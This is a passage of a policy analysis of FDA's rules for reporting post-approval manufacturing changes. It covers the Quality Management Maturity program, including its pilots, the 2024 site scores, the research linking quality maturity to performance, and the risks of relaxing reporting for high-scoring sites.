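Tying the relief to OAI lets companies know in advance how they could lose the lighter categories, and they can look up the classification. FDA also avoids a second dispute about whether a site that complies with GMP manages its changes well enough. However, an inspector who doubts a site's change management, but not the safety of its medicines, may be reluctant to recommend the most serious classification just to end a reporting privilege. European regulators face a similar problem with their GMP certificates. A separate finding on change management that suspended only the lighter categories would let FDA respond to such doubts earlier.

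### How lighter reporting returns

To get its relief back, the site has to correct the deficiencies and satisfy FDA that it complies with GMP. The office that handled the case then sends another letter saying the site has dealt with the concerns about its change management. The site again informs the companies whose medicines it makes. Once FDA has also removed the alert from its system, FDA staff may accept supplements under the PLCM document as before.

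The company doesn't have to repeat its scientific case, because the studies that justified a CBE-30 for larger batches are as sound as they were before the inspection and FDA never removed the category from the application. But if the agency asked the company to change the established conditions themselves, the company would normally need a PAS to change them back under the FDA draft guidance.

MAPP 5018.3 sets no minimum period for the suspension and no probation afterward. Its steps also do not include a new assessment of the whole PQS by the Office of Quality Surveillance, which made the original assessment. As a result, FDA can treat two sites with the same history differently. Suppose both receive an OAI classification, correct their faults and move to "voluntary action indicated" in the same month. The site that already had lighter categories can use them again as soon as FDA has sent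 its letter and removed the alert. If the other site asks for such categories for the first time, FDA treats its recent OAI classification as a warning sign for five years.

A site that expects to wait years to regain reduced reporting has less reason to fix its change management promptly. But a site can rewrite its procedures in a few weeks, and showing that people follow them when a deadline is close takes longer. FDA could restore the CBE-30 categories first, then wait for a year of satisfactory change records before restoring the categories that let a company report a change only in its annual report.

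## FDA's quality management maturity program and its pilots

Inspection classifications show FDA which sites fall short of GMP but are less useful for ranking the sites that comply. Since 2020 the agency has been developing a separate assessment, the quality management maturity (QMM) program, to score how far a site's practices go beyond the legal minimum. Companies at first had reason to expect lighter change reporting in return for a high score, but FDA now gives them a report and some advice instead.

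### Shortages and the market for quality

In 2018, members of Congress requested an inquiry into drug shortages, and the program grew out of that inquiry. A task force of federal agencies studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. The 62% figure that the One Voice of Quality campaign later cited comes from this study. The task force's summary, FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), attributes the shortages to economic forces: old generic drugs earn too little, buyers don't reward good quality management, and logistical and regulatory obstacles slow the recovery after a disruption.

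The second cause is the one that led to QMM. A hospital can compare the prices of two generic injections, but it often doesn't know which sites made them or how well those sites are run. Suppose one site replaces its pumps before they wear out and charges $2.10 a vial, while a competitor runs its pumps until they break and charges $2.00. The hospital sees only the price difference, so it buys from the competitor, and the first site has to cut its maintenance budget or lose the business. The hospital finds out about the poor maintenance when the competitor's pumps fail and deliveries stop.

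The task force therefore recommended a rating for each site. Companies could decide whether to disclose their ratings, but buyers could insist on seeing them. The reward for a high rating would come from buyers, who could pay more for the site's drugs or promise to buy a fixed volume. The task force noted that a company trying to increase production may need approvals from many national regulators, but its recommendation on ratings didn't make those approvals easier for highly rated sites to get.

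Quality is still the largest recorded cause of shortages. Twum (2026), in *An Update on CDER’s Quality Management Maturity Program*, attributes 42% of new shortages in 2022–2024 to quality problems or manufacturing delays, 32% to higher demand, 10% to a lack of active ingredients, and 4% each to disasters and discontinued products. (CDER is FDA's Center for Drug Evaluation and Research, which runs the program.) These shares total 92%. Twum attributes the gap to rounding, but rounding five figures can't account for eight points, so some shortages presumably had other causes. In an earlier count for 2022–2023, Harouaka (2025), in *CDER’s Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program*, put quality and demand at 40% each.

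The 42% is only a rough guide to what better quality management could prevent. It includes manufacturing delays, and a site can fall behind schedule for reasons unrelated to its PQS. On the other hand, some active ingredient shortages may have started with a quality problem at a supplier. The drop from 62% isn't clear evidence of progress, because the task force studied a defined set of drugs, while the newer figures come from FDA's internal data.

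FDA had earlier planned to collect quality metrics, such as the share of batches that pass. It issued a revised draft guidance on them in 2016 and sought industry's views through two voluntary programs in 2018. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Announces Third Year of Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Program* (2026) describes QMM as what this plan eventually became, but Brevig's *News on FDA's Quality Management Maturity Program* (2023) treats the two as separate programs, with metrics as one component of maturity. Metrics would still be useful alongside a QMM score because, as FDA's *CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* points out, an assessment describes a site at one point in time, while metrics could show how it performs between visits.

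### The pilots of 2020 to 2022

In October 2020 FDA invited volunteers for two pilots. FDA's *Quality Management Maturity for Finished Dosage Forms Pilot Program* (2020) covered US sites that make finished drugs, and a companion FDA notice covered foreign sites that make active ingredients. The pilots were split between domestic and foreign sites because their funding came from different sources. Each had room for nine sites, and seven US and eight foreign sites took part. Sites with an OAI classification in the previous five years were not eligible.

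FDA hired a different contractor for each pilot and had its own staff observe. *CDER’s Quality Management Maturity Pilots* (Maguire, 2022) describes how the pilots worked. Pacific Force Consulting Group, which assessed the US sites, asked each site to rate itself on 24 questions and then held a follow-up discussion. Shabas Solutions, which assessed the foreign sites, did not use a self-rating. It took staff through 66 questions, and sites could upload supporting documents. Because of the pandemic, both contractors conducted their assessments by video.

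Both pilots used five levels, named initial, developmental, defined, managed and optimized in Maguire's slides. To choose a level, Pacific Force's assessors considered whether a site had an approach to the subject, applied it, learned from it, integrated it with the rest of the business and got results. They then picked a percentage within the range for that level. If their percentages differed by more than 15%, they had to reach a consensus.

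Maguire's presentation includes part of a sample report on a US site. The site and the assessors gave the same level on six of the nine items, and the assessors gave a higher level than the site on the other three, including internal communications. This is only a sample, but sites had little reason to overrate themselves in a pilot where nothing depended on the result. Self-ratings would probably be different if a high rating led to lighter reporting.

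Many of FDA's lessons concerned the questions. Some combined several questions in one, and participants found them hard to follow. Subjects such as QRM came up under more than one heading, so a site weak in QRM could lose points for it repeatedly. The contractors also lacked a standard way to score a question that a site couldn't answer. Strict time limits for each question didn't work, because some subjects needed much longer than others.

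Maguire advised assessors to lecture less, avoid tangents that only satisfied their curiosity, and ask fewer leading questions. A question like "Do you review risks after a change?" invites a yes, so an assessor learns more by asking to see the last change that made the site revise its risk assessment. Maguire also recommended talking to managers and staff separately, since an operator may not want to contradict a manager who is in the room.

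FDA concluded that its ratings needed objective criteria to distinguish the levels, several assessors for each site, and documents to back up the answers. The two contractors had used such different methods that FDA couldn't directly compare the two pilots' results. Participants were mostly positive, although each put in roughly 100 hours. Some said the assessment raised subjects they had never considered, despite all their previous audits.

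FDA then asked its outside advisers whether to go ahead. On November 2, 2022, the committee voted 9–0 in favor of a QMM program that would give companies an incentive to invest in better quality management, according to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of Pharmaceutical Science and Clinical Pharmacology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2022). Several members warned that the program would be hard to implement. FDA didn't specify the incentive in its question, so the vote is not an endorsement of lighter change reporting for high scorers.

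### The current assessment

FDA then wrote its own protocol. FDA's *CDER's Quality Management Maturity (QMM) Program* (2023) sets out its five practice areas, paraphrased in the table.

| Practice area | What assessors may examine | What a less mature site does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Management commitment to quality | Quality goals, resources, management reviews | Doesn't fund improvements or explain its goals to staff |
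| Business continuity | Backup supplies, maintenance, plans for disruptions | Misjudges the risks in its supply chain |
| Advanced PQS | QRM, corrective and preventive action, change management | Reacts to failures but does little to prevent them |
| Technical excellence | Reliability and use of data, new technology | Struggles to combine data from different sources |
| Employee engagement and empowerment | Whether staff suggest improvements and know how their work affects patients | Misses chances to ask staff for ideas |

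The range is wide because FDA designed the program to prevent shortages. The third area matters most for change reporting. A second supplier and a good maintenance schedule help keep a medicine in stock, but they are little help in deciding whether switching to a larger blender requires a CBE-30 supplement.

Twum (2026), in *QMM as a Framework for Driving Operational Performance and Business Excellence*, uses machine maintenance as an example of maturity. A less mature site services its machines on the vendor's recommended schedule, while a more mature one studies how often its own machines have failed and plans maintenance and production around that. An inspector might find no fault with either approach.

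For each question, a rubric describes what a site must do to reach each level. FDA has published one example, on how the site uses risk management to inform its decisions.

| Level | Use of risk in decisions |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The site doesn't consider risk |
| 2 | It considers risk inconsistently |
| 3 | It considers risk systematically in commercial manufacturing |
| 4 | It considers risk systematically at all stages of the product's life |
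| 5 | It has optimized risk-based decisions at all stages |

The two tablet makers that changed their lubricant show how this might work. The hasty site wrote "none, same specification" in place of a risk assessment, so it would probably get a 2, if it takes other changes more seriously. The careful site would get at least a 3, and a 4 if its scientists work the same way during development. Level 5 is harder to apply, because assessors could reasonably disagree about when a site has "optimized" its decisions.

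Before a visit, the site receives a questionnaire that lists the topics, so it can prepare examples and choose the right staff. Three assessors then spend up to five days on the assessment. In 2024 each team consisted of two FDA employees and a contractor, according to FDA's *Additional Information Regarding the January 25, 2024 Federal Register Notice*. FDA later planned to use only CDER staff. FDA keeps inspection staff off the teams so that the site's employees can speak openly. The site must support an answer with evidence to get full credit for it.

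Afterward, the site receives a report with its scores and, for each practice area, two or three strengths and two or three suggestions for improvement, or 10 to 15 suggestions in all. FDA encourages the site to choose at least one suggestion and write a plan with measurable goals. For example, a site with a low QRM score might plan to have a development scientist review the risk assessment for every major change after a set date. FDA discusses the plan with the site after about three months and its progress after about six. These steps don't include a second scoring, so FDA can learn whether the scientist did the reviews but not how much the site's QRM score would have risen.

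### What the nine sites scored in 2024

FDA first used the protocol between June and December 2024, at nine sites that it identifies only by letter. It assessed four in person, one remotely and four with a mix of both. Twum gives the scores below. The averages are simple means of those scores. The last column shows the QRM part of the advanced PQS score.

| Site | Management commitment | Business continuity | Advanced PQS | Technical excellence | Employee engagement | Average of the five areas | QRM only |
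| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| B | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| C | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| D | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| E | 4.6 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| F | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| G | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| H | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
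| I | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 3.3 |

Employee engagement has the highest average score and advanced PQS the lowest, just 0.02 points below technical excellence. Nine volunteer sites are too few to represent the industry, but every one of them scored higher on employee engagement than on advanced PQS. This could mean that engaged employees are more common than good quality systems, or that the questions about employees were easier to score well on.

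The QRM result is more troubling for anyone who wants to relax change reporting. QRM averaged 3.3, the lowest of the twelve component scores Twum presented, which cover every practice area except business continuity. The next lowest were data excellence at 3.4 and knowledge management at 3.6. A company needs both QRM and knowledge management, the two "enablers" in ICH Q10, to choose a reporting category sensibly.

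A score of about 3 isn't a bad result, though. In FDA's example, a level 3 site systematically considers risk in commercial manufacturing, where most changes to approved medicines take place. It lacks the same discipline over the rest of the product's life, which could matter when the warning about a new lubricant is in a development report, as it was at the careful tablet maker.

The QRM scores of sites A and G, 2.5 and 2.2, are harder to excuse. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *QMM* that participants needed a clean FDA inspection record, so both sites had satisfied the inspectors. This supports FDA's premise that sites with acceptable inspection results can differ greatly in how well they manage quality. It also means an inspection record alone is a poor basis for deciding which manufacturers deserve lighter reporting.

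The published scores do not show how well any of the nine sites manages changes. In 2023 FDA listed change management as one of the subjects within advanced PQS, but the 2024 breakdown of that area shows only QRM and continual improvement. Assessors may have asked about changes under either heading.

Each site's advanced PQS score also matches the average of its two components, apart from rounding, so a strength in one can hide a weakness in the other. Site B scored a perfect 5.0 for continual improvement and 3.3 for QRM, for an overall 4.2. A site that is eager to improve its process but only moderately good at judging risk might especially need a reviewer to look at its changes first.

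### How consistent the scoring was

FDA concluded that the protocol could distinguish between sites and between practice areas at the same site. It also found that assessors had scored some questions inconsistently and that the rubrics for these needed to be simpler. Some questions were so unclear that sites didn't give the information FDA wanted. Participants also complained of repetition, according to FDA's *Voluntary Quality Management Maturity Prototype Assessment Protocol Evaluation Program* (2025), although the agency had already learned of this problem from the pilots.

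Twum doesn't report how often assessors disagreed or by how much. FDA says it monitored differences within each team and resolved them, so every site has a single agreed score, but another team might have agreed on a different one. If agreed scores can easily differ by half a point between teams, site D's 4.0 average is indistinguishable from site H's 3.7.

Having the same three people score all five areas in the same week could also introduce error. Sites that did well in one area in 2024 tended to do well in the others, and site G scored below 3 in all five. Good managers probably do improve a whole site, but assessors who are impressed by a site's leaders may also score its data more generously. FDA could check for this by giving some of the written evidence to assessors who haven't met the staff.

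### The second and third cohorts

FDA made the protocol shorter and clearer, updated the rubric and recruited a second group of up to nine sites. It also dropped a rule that a site must have had a routine inspection in the previous five years. One such inspection at any time is now enough if the site's current classification is not OAI. This makes more sites eligible, but some may not have been inspected for a long time.

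The second cohort's assessments were due to run from September 2025 to April 2026. In February 2026, FDA announced a third cohort, again for up to nine sites, and accepted requests until April 13. In its announcement, FDA (2026) said it wanted more experience with the tool to ensure that assessments were consistent and meaningful. As of November 2026, the program's web page, *CDER Quality Management Maturity*, contained no results from either cohort.

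When the results appear, they will be hard to compare with the 2024 scores. An average of 3.8 for QRM, for instance, could mean that the new sites are better at it or that the simplified rubric is easier to satisfy. FDA could distinguish between these explanations by applying the new rubric to the evidence it collected in 2024. Even if FDA fills every place, it will have used the protocol at only 27 sites in three years.

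### What became of the promised reward

When the pilots began, FDA wrote in a notice that it "can exercise a more flexible regulatory approach" toward manufacturers with mature quality systems, but it didn't specify there which rules it would relax. *US FDA Launches Quality Maturity Pilot Program That Rewards High-Performing Manufacturers*, an article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that FDA would give high scorers regulatory flexibility, which could extend to post-approval changes.

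FDA made the connection itself two years later, in a briefing document for the advisory committee. FDA (2022) wrote that perhaps the most immediate benefit of the ratings was that they "would ease the process of regulating post-approval changes". A rating would help FDA decide whether a company had the effective PQS that ICH Q12 requires. But the same document lists "how to use QMM ratings to enable regulatory flexibility" among the problems FDA still had to solve, along with how to keep QMM clearly separate from compliance.

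The reward still seemed likely in March 2023, when Brevig wrote that FDA intended to offer fewer inspections and more flexibility in making changes. According to PDA Letter, the Parenteral Drug Association's magazine, this flexibility might let companies cover a change at all their sites with one submission and make some changes through their quality systems without reporting them.

FDA's own staff were more cautious. In *Quality Management Maturity (QMM)*, Rakala (2023) said the program "enables potential regulatory flexibility" for changes after approval, but listed incentives among the issues FDA had not yet settled. Pink Sheet's *What Carrots Will US FDA Offer For Quality Management Maturity Participation?* also reported that the agency had made no final decision on incentives.

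Rakala also presented a poll on the biggest potential benefit of taking part. Of the 279 answers, 163 were for finding ways to improve, 61 for better insight into the supply chain and 37 for incentives from FDA. Only one was for incentives from purchasers, which had been the task force's main idea. The poll may have encouraged FDA to think that sites would volunteer without a regulatory reward. However, the people who answered weren't deciding whether to spend 100 hours on the free assessment, so the poll may not be a good guide to how many sites would volunteer.

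The four goals Twum presented in April 2026 were to foster a quality culture, recognize sites with advanced practices, suggest improvements and reduce the risk of shortages. None of them mentions change reporting. FDA had listed essentially the same goals in August 2023, when its staff were still describing reduced reporting as a possible reward. The program's web page in November 2026 didn't mention reduced reporting either.

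Recognition is the only one of these goals that resembles a reward for a high score, and FDA doesn't explain what form it will take. The task force's plan for buyers hasn't been carried out either. FDA published the 2024 scores without naming the sites, so a hospital still can't use them to choose between two injections.

In June 2026 Twum instead described business benefits, such as more reliable equipment, less waste from failed batches and more applications approved on the first attempt. Better maintenance and planning would bring a site these benefits whether or not FDA had scored it. The assessment may usefully show managers where to start, but it isn't a regulatory privilege. Twum also said that FDA cannot use QMM in place of inspections.

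FDA has not published any case in which a QMM score changed a reporting category. Because the sites are anonymous, outsiders cannot check whether site E, for example, later obtained lighter reporting. If it did, the decision would have depended on the company's scientific case and on a PQS assessment, which is now used for the purpose FDA had once proposed for QMM ratings.

The 2023 white paper doesn't completely rule out a future link between QMM assessments and reduced change reporting. It says that FDA does not intend to use information from the assessments to evaluate compliance or "support regulatory actions". Companies would normally take that phrase to mean enforcement. The paper doesn't discuss granting a site a lighter reporting category, which is also a regulatory decision, but a favorable one.

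### Could a score support lighter reporting?

There is a good case for trying. Three assessors who spend five days at a site put in 15 working days, while a single European inspector may have half a day or a day for a pilot visit. The assessors can also ask about subjects that FDA's files often leave out. If a company has received a favorable report on its QRM, it seems wasteful for the PQS assessor to search old inspection reports for hints about its QRM.

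FDA would then have to decide which score to use. Requiring an average of at least 4 across the five areas would admit sites B, C, E and F, although B and C scored only 3.3 for QRM. Site D would miss by 0.02 points. Requiring a 4 in QRM would admit only E and F. Requiring a 3 in QRM would admit seven of the nine sites, but five of those scored between 3.0 and 3.3, so a slightly stricter team of assessors could have failed most of them. FDA has found that its assessors are inconsistent on some questions, and such unstable scores are better suited to giving advice than to granting a legal privilege.

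FDA could avoid setting a threshold by letting companies attach their QMM report to a request for established conditions. The PQS assessor would read the explanation behind the QRM score and decide how much weight to give it. Companies would mostly submit good reports, but FDA couldn't hold a missing report against a company because so few sites have been assessed.

Even this could make sites less candid. A manager who expects only advice can show the assessors a change that went badly and ask what the site should have done. If FDA might later use the report to help decide whether the company needs a PAS or a CBE-30 for its next increase in batch size, the manager has a reason to show them a change that went well.

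## Whether quality maturity predicts reliable manufacturing

Lighter reporting depends on the prediction that a site with a good quality system will handle its next change well, even without prior review. FDA staff believe more generally that good quality systems lead to reliable manufacturing. *Lessons from CDER’s Quality Management Maturity Pilot Programs* (Maguire, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) states that advanced quality systems "prevent problems before they occur". FDA has funded research on parts of this claim since 2016. The researchers have compared quality practices with deliveries, rejected batches and inspection results, which are easier to count than badly handled changes.

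### The benchmarking study of 208 sites

*Benchmarking the Quality Practices of Global Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Fellows, Friedli and colleagues, 2022) covers 208 sites in 52 countries. FDA paid the data company Dun & Bradstreet and the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland for the work, and several FDA staff were co-authors. All the sites volunteered, and each rated itself from 1 to 5 on 18 quality practices and reported its own figures for 13 performance measures.

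The researchers compared each site's figures with those of similar sites and averaged the results into four scores. The delivery score covers on-time delivery from suppliers and to customers, complaints, and laboratory lead times. The quality score includes rejected batches, recurring deviations and the time a site takes to close an investigation. The other two cover maintenance and people.

Only five of the 18 practices had a statistically significant positive correlation with any score, and that score was always delivery. The table gives their rank correlations, where 1 means the sites rank in the same order on both measures and 0 means no relationship.

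| Practice | Correlation with delivery | Correlation with quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical process control | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| QRM for all products, with trained staff | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Spare parts for bottleneck machines | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Orderly, well-kept workplaces ("5S") | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Checks on whether corrective actions worked | 0.17 | 0.06 |

These relationships are weak. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.21 means that, of two sites picked at random, the one with better QRM also delivers more reliably about 57% of the time. For the quality score, with a correlation of 0.04, the figure is about 51%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

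The paper also compares average delivery scores, where the differences look larger. Sites with strong QRM averaged 48.7 and the rest 37.9. The 29% of sites that were strong in at least four of the five practices averaged 54.7, against 42.0 for the others. But the researchers used the data to choose the cutoffs for "strong" that best separated good deliverers from bad ones, which exaggerates the differences. A site needed a 5 for corrective action but only a 3 for statistical process control.

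Self-rating is another problem because someone who thinks well of a site may rate both its practices and its performance generously, which would create a correlation by itself. Generous ratings can also hide a real relationship, because if most sites rate themselves highly, the ratings can't distinguish good sites from overconfident ones. In this study, 72% of the sites gave themselves a 4 or 5 for QRM, whereas FDA's assessors, using a different rubric, later rated only two of nine volunteer sites above 4.

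Fellows and colleagues concede that a practice with no correlation could still be valuable and that they found only correlations. A profitable company, for example, can afford both spare parts and prompt deliveries without one causing the other. Fellows and colleagues still suggest that maturity could inform FDA's PQS assessments and so support lighter reporting under ICH Q12. Their data give little support for this, because prompt delivery, though valuable to a hospital, reveals little about whether a site would notice that a new lubricant slows dissolution.

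### Quality metrics and inspection results

St. Gallen had already worked for FDA on quality metrics, the figures that FDA once planned to collect from every manufacturer. The agency awarded St. Gallen a one-year grant in 2016 and extended it twice. FDA's draft guidance named three metrics: the share of batches accepted, the rate of product complaints, and the share of failed laboratory results that a site later dismissed as invalid. Bernasconi, Friedli and Calnan point out in *Shaping the Future of Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Quality* that FDA offered no scientific evidence for choosing these three.

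In 2018 FDA welcomed the University of St. Gallen's finding that sites with high scores on ten metrics also tended to have robust quality systems, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Lauds St. Gallen's Findings On 10 Metrics For Ensuring Drug Quality* (2018). An agency official admitted that some of the metrics FDA had proposed were "not the best". The research also found that judging a site by its resources can be misleading, since sites with weak quality systems employed relatively more quality staff to handle the problems caused by unstable processes.

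Bernasconi and colleagues write that the link between quality maturity and quality metrics "has not been quantified yet". VanDuyse (2021), in *ICH Q10 Impact Determination*, found that sites used more of the recommended practices after ICH published Q10, but this doesn't show whether the quality of their medicines improved.

Inspection results have an advantage over the benchmarking data because they are not self-reported. *Analysis of the effects of Operational Excellence implementation on Inspection Outcomes* (Eich and Friedli, 2021) combined St. Gallen's data on sites with FDA's published inspection results. Sites with more advanced management practices were more likely to have favorable inspections, especially if they were strong in quality management. The sample was small and overrepresented European sites, and the researchers could not rule out that a third factor, such as money, explained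 both the management practices and the inspection results.

Another set of St. Gallen figures is less encouraging. *From Quality Maturity to Quality Performance* (Friedli, 2021) sorts sites in the United States, Europe and India into four groups by high or low maturity and high or low performance, and gives the share of each group's inspections that ended with no action indicated. Among sites with similar performance, the more mature ones had a higher share in three of six comparisons (two per region) and a lower share in the other three. Among sites with similar maturity, the better performers had a higher share in five of six.

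So a site's results may be a better guide than its practices, though these figures aren't enough to establish that. Friedli doesn't give the size of the groups, and two of them had no clean inspections, which suggests that those two were very small.

Friedli and Bernasconi (2024), in *Building Quality Management Science to Improve Drug Manufacturing*, trained a machine-learning model to predict a site's inspection results from its performance, its maturity, its compliance history and public information about it on the web. The model first separates clean inspections from all others, which it did with 57% accuracy. It then separates inspections that ended in "voluntary action indicated" from those that ended in "official action indicated" (OAI), which it did with 88% accuracy. Two other versions with less data were 75% and 70% accurate in the second step.

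When one result is much more common than the other, a model can achieve high accuracy just by always guessing the common one. The researchers therefore also report F1 scores, which fall when a model misses cases or raises false alarms. The F1 score was 67% for OAI inspections and 27% for clean ones. The model was much better at identifying sites in serious trouble than at identifying good sites, which are the ones a regulator needs to identify when granting relief.

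Sixteen of the model's 37 inputs came from compliance history, and seven came from maturity. Friedli and Bernasconi say that the model needs a mix of all four kinds of input to be accurate. Their "excellence score" for ranking sites gives maturity more weight than performance because they regard maturity as the basis of lasting results. They may be right, but Friedli's earlier comparisons don't show it.

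### How far to trust inspections

All this assumes that a clean inspection means good quality, which FDA itself doubted in 2015 when it set up its Office of Pharmaceutical Quality. It wrote that inspection findings "have not been a reliable predictor of the state of quality". Inspectors could cover only some of a site's products and processes, and often worked without the details in the approved application. The agency also admitted that it lacked the resources to review annual reports comprehensively. Moving a change from a CBE-30 to the annual report may therefore mean that nobody at FDA ever studies it closely.

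FDA gave no figures for its statement about inspections, and research on medical devices suggests the opposite. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) followed device plants over seven years and found that inspection results predicted recalls, but became unreliable as the same investigator returned to the same plant. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a recall was 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found. The paper recommends rotating investigators. If the same is true of drug plants, a site with a long record of good reports from the same investigator deserves less credit than the record suggests.

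FDA has revised its drug inspection program since 2015, so its earlier judgment may now be too harsh. But the agency's PQS assessors still depend heavily on inspection reports, which go out of date. A study of FDA's foreign inspections from 2012 to 2022, by Emily Cuddy of Duke University and colleagues, found that sites complied less well the longer they had gone without an inspection, RAPS reported. Friedli and Bernasconi describe a similar decline in quality practices, and say that inspections make sites more willing to improve but that this effect also fades.

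A company's reputation is an even weaker guide. Johnson & Johnson became a standard example of responsible conduct in 1982, when it withdrew Tylenol across the United States after somebody poisoned capsules of the painkiller. In 2009 a customer complained of black specks in a bottle of Infants' Tylenol, which the company's subsidiary McNeil made in Fort Washington, Pennsylvania. According to the criminal charge to which McNeil later pleaded guilty, it had repeatedly found metal particles during production at the site but had not completed a plan for corrective and preventive action.

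In April 2010 McNeil recalled more than 40 liquid medicines for infants and children and closed the production lines. It pleaded guilty in 2015 and paid $25 million. The failure was in corrective action, one of the four elements of the ICH Q10 model, at a company many people would have trusted without checking. However, nobody had given the site a maturity score, so the case is not evidence against formal assessment.

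### The economics of quality management

In July 2025, FDA published a white paper arguing that better quality management pays for itself. The agency claims that companies that invest in quality management can have lower costs from defects, waste and recalls than companies that don't (Eglovitch, 2025, *Investment in quality management can reduce defects and recalls, FDA says*).

FDA's model adds what a company spends on quality to what it loses through failures. As spending rises, this total cost falls to a minimum, then rises again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first $1 million spent prevents $3 million of losses, the second prevents $1.5 million and the third prevents only $600,000. Total cost is lowest if the company stops after the second million, because the third costs more than it saves. Stopping after the first would still leave the company $2 million better off, which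 is why FDA says that investment need not be "all-or-nothing".

The evidence for the size of these savings is thin. FDA cites cuts of more than half in defects and 75% in waste, and says companies could move a quarter of their staff from troubleshooting to other work. Claud and Schwartz (2025), in *CDER White Paper Promotes FDA’s View of the Benefits of Investing*, object that the agency relies on case studies and anecdotes rather than rigorous econometric analysis. Companies also publicize their successes more readily than their failures, so case studies tend to overstate the return.

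The model leaves out what FDA calls the "external complexities of the pharmaceutical market". The 2019 task force on shortages focused mainly on those complexities and found that buyers don't reward good quality management. If a company could recover its investment through lower waste alone, the lack of a reward from buyers would matter much less. Perhaps many managers have overlooked these savings, or perhaps the savings are large at some sites but small at the old generic factories where shortages tend to start.

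### The outcome that nobody has measured

These studies cover deliveries, rejected batches, inspections, recalls and costs. None measures how well a site's unreviewed changes turn out, or whether a site with a higher maturity score makes fewer bad changes. The outcomes they do measure are only loosely related to this. A site can reject few batches because it rarely changes anything, and a site that improves its process every month may have more deviations to investigate.

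A direct study would be fairly simple. Researchers would score a group of sites on quality maturity, list the changes each site made without prior approval, and count how many the site had to reverse or later linked to a defect. Suppose 1% of changes go wrong at good sites and 2% at poor ones. Researchers would need about 2,300 changes from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each site makes 300 changes a year, eight good sites and eight poor ones would produce enough in one year. A real study would need more sites, because changes at the same site tend to go wrong for the same reasons.

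Getting reliable data is the harder part, because the sites that handle changes worst are also the least likely to notice that a change caused a problem. FDA could help by matching the changes with complaints and field alerts. Fellows and colleagues propose a similar approach for future research on maturity, and also suggest choosing the sites at random.

### Industry's objections and FDA's replies

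FDA took public comments on the QMM program from September 15 to December 14, 2023. Companies and their advisers have raised objections elsewhere since then.

Time is an obvious concern, since each participant in the early pilots spent roughly 100 hours on its assessment. Claud and Schwartz, who write for the FDA Law Blog, add that FDA asks executives to pursue both profit and public health without telling them how to balance the two. FDA answers that a company can start small and choose the investments that suit it. In its 2023 white paper on QMM, the agency also suggested that a site might agree to be assessed on only some of the five practice areas. That would save time, but a site worried about its QRM could then leave out the area that matters most for change reporting.

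Drug companies also complain that the rewards are unclear. Vinther and colleagues trace the problem to ICH Q10, which introduced new documentation requirements and offered only an "opportunity" in return. FDA now responds mainly by citing the business benefits of quality. Twum describes these benefits as potential, and they don't include permission to make low-risk changes without waiting.

A QMM assessment can also look like one more inspection, on top of those by FDA, foreign regulators and customers. FDA replies that QMM doesn't evaluate compliance with GMP, but this also means that a site gets no relief from inspections for hosting an assessment. Bernasconi and colleagues had hoped that if companies regularly sent FDA their operating data, the agency might make routine inspections shorter or less frequent.

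Published ratings could do another kind of harm. If FDA gave a site a 2 and hospitals stopped buying from it, the site would have less money for improvements, and the hospitals could run short if no competitor had spare capacity. FDA currently avoids this by keeping the scores private. Under the 2023 white paper, a site may learn how it compares with similar sites but not which ones they are. This protects weak sites from losing customers but gives up the reward from buyers that the task force wanted.

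The best-supported objection is that FDA could predict problems from better data. Bernasconi and colleagues argue that FDA chooses sites to inspect mainly by their compliance history, and that operating data would improve its choices. FDA has partly accepted the point. Citeline's *US FDA's Surveillance Office Using Predictive Analytics To Measure Pharmaceutical Quality* reports that FDA staff analyzed 346 field alert reports in a pilot and found they could help identify sites that investigate root causes badly. But field alerts come after failures, so they can't replace an assessment of how a site prepares for a change.

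### Preparing for the score

Once a score brings a reward, sites will try to raise it, and the benchmarking questionnaire might make that easy. A site rates itself 4 for corrective action if it measures whether its corrections work and follows up the ones that don't. To reach 5, it must also review and update those measures regularly. A manager could meet that requirement by holding an annual meeting and keeping minutes, without making the site's corrections any more effective.

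Sites can manipulate performance figures too. A site can relabel repeated deviations or shorten its investigation times by closing files sooner. Closing files sooner makes the site harder to judge and may make its quality worse.

Twum reports that less mature sites tend to make improvements in response to failures or because they expect a preapproval inspection. These sites are also the most likely to make improvements because they expect a maturity assessment. The evidence that FDA's assessors ask for gives some protection against this, but the best protection at present is that a high score brings so little benefit. If FDA reduced reporting for sites with high scores, assessors would need to rely more on evidence that a site can't easily prepare, such as a random selection of old change records.

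### How many poor sites would get relief

No one has published a figure for how often a PQS or QMM assessment passes a site that it should fail. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 sites apply for lighter reporting and 200 of them are poor at managing changes. If the assessment passes one in five of the poor sites and 90% of the 800 good ones, then 40 poor sites and 720 good sites qualify. About 5% of the 760 qualifying sites are poor.

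The result depends heavily on who applies, as the table shows for the same assessment.

| Poor sites among 1,000 applicants | Poor sites that get relief | Good sites that get relief | Poor share of all sites with relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 200 | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| 400 | 80 | 540 | 12.9% |

If mostly good sites volunteer, even a mediocre assessment does little harm. The danger grows if the scheme becomes so attractive that everyone applies.

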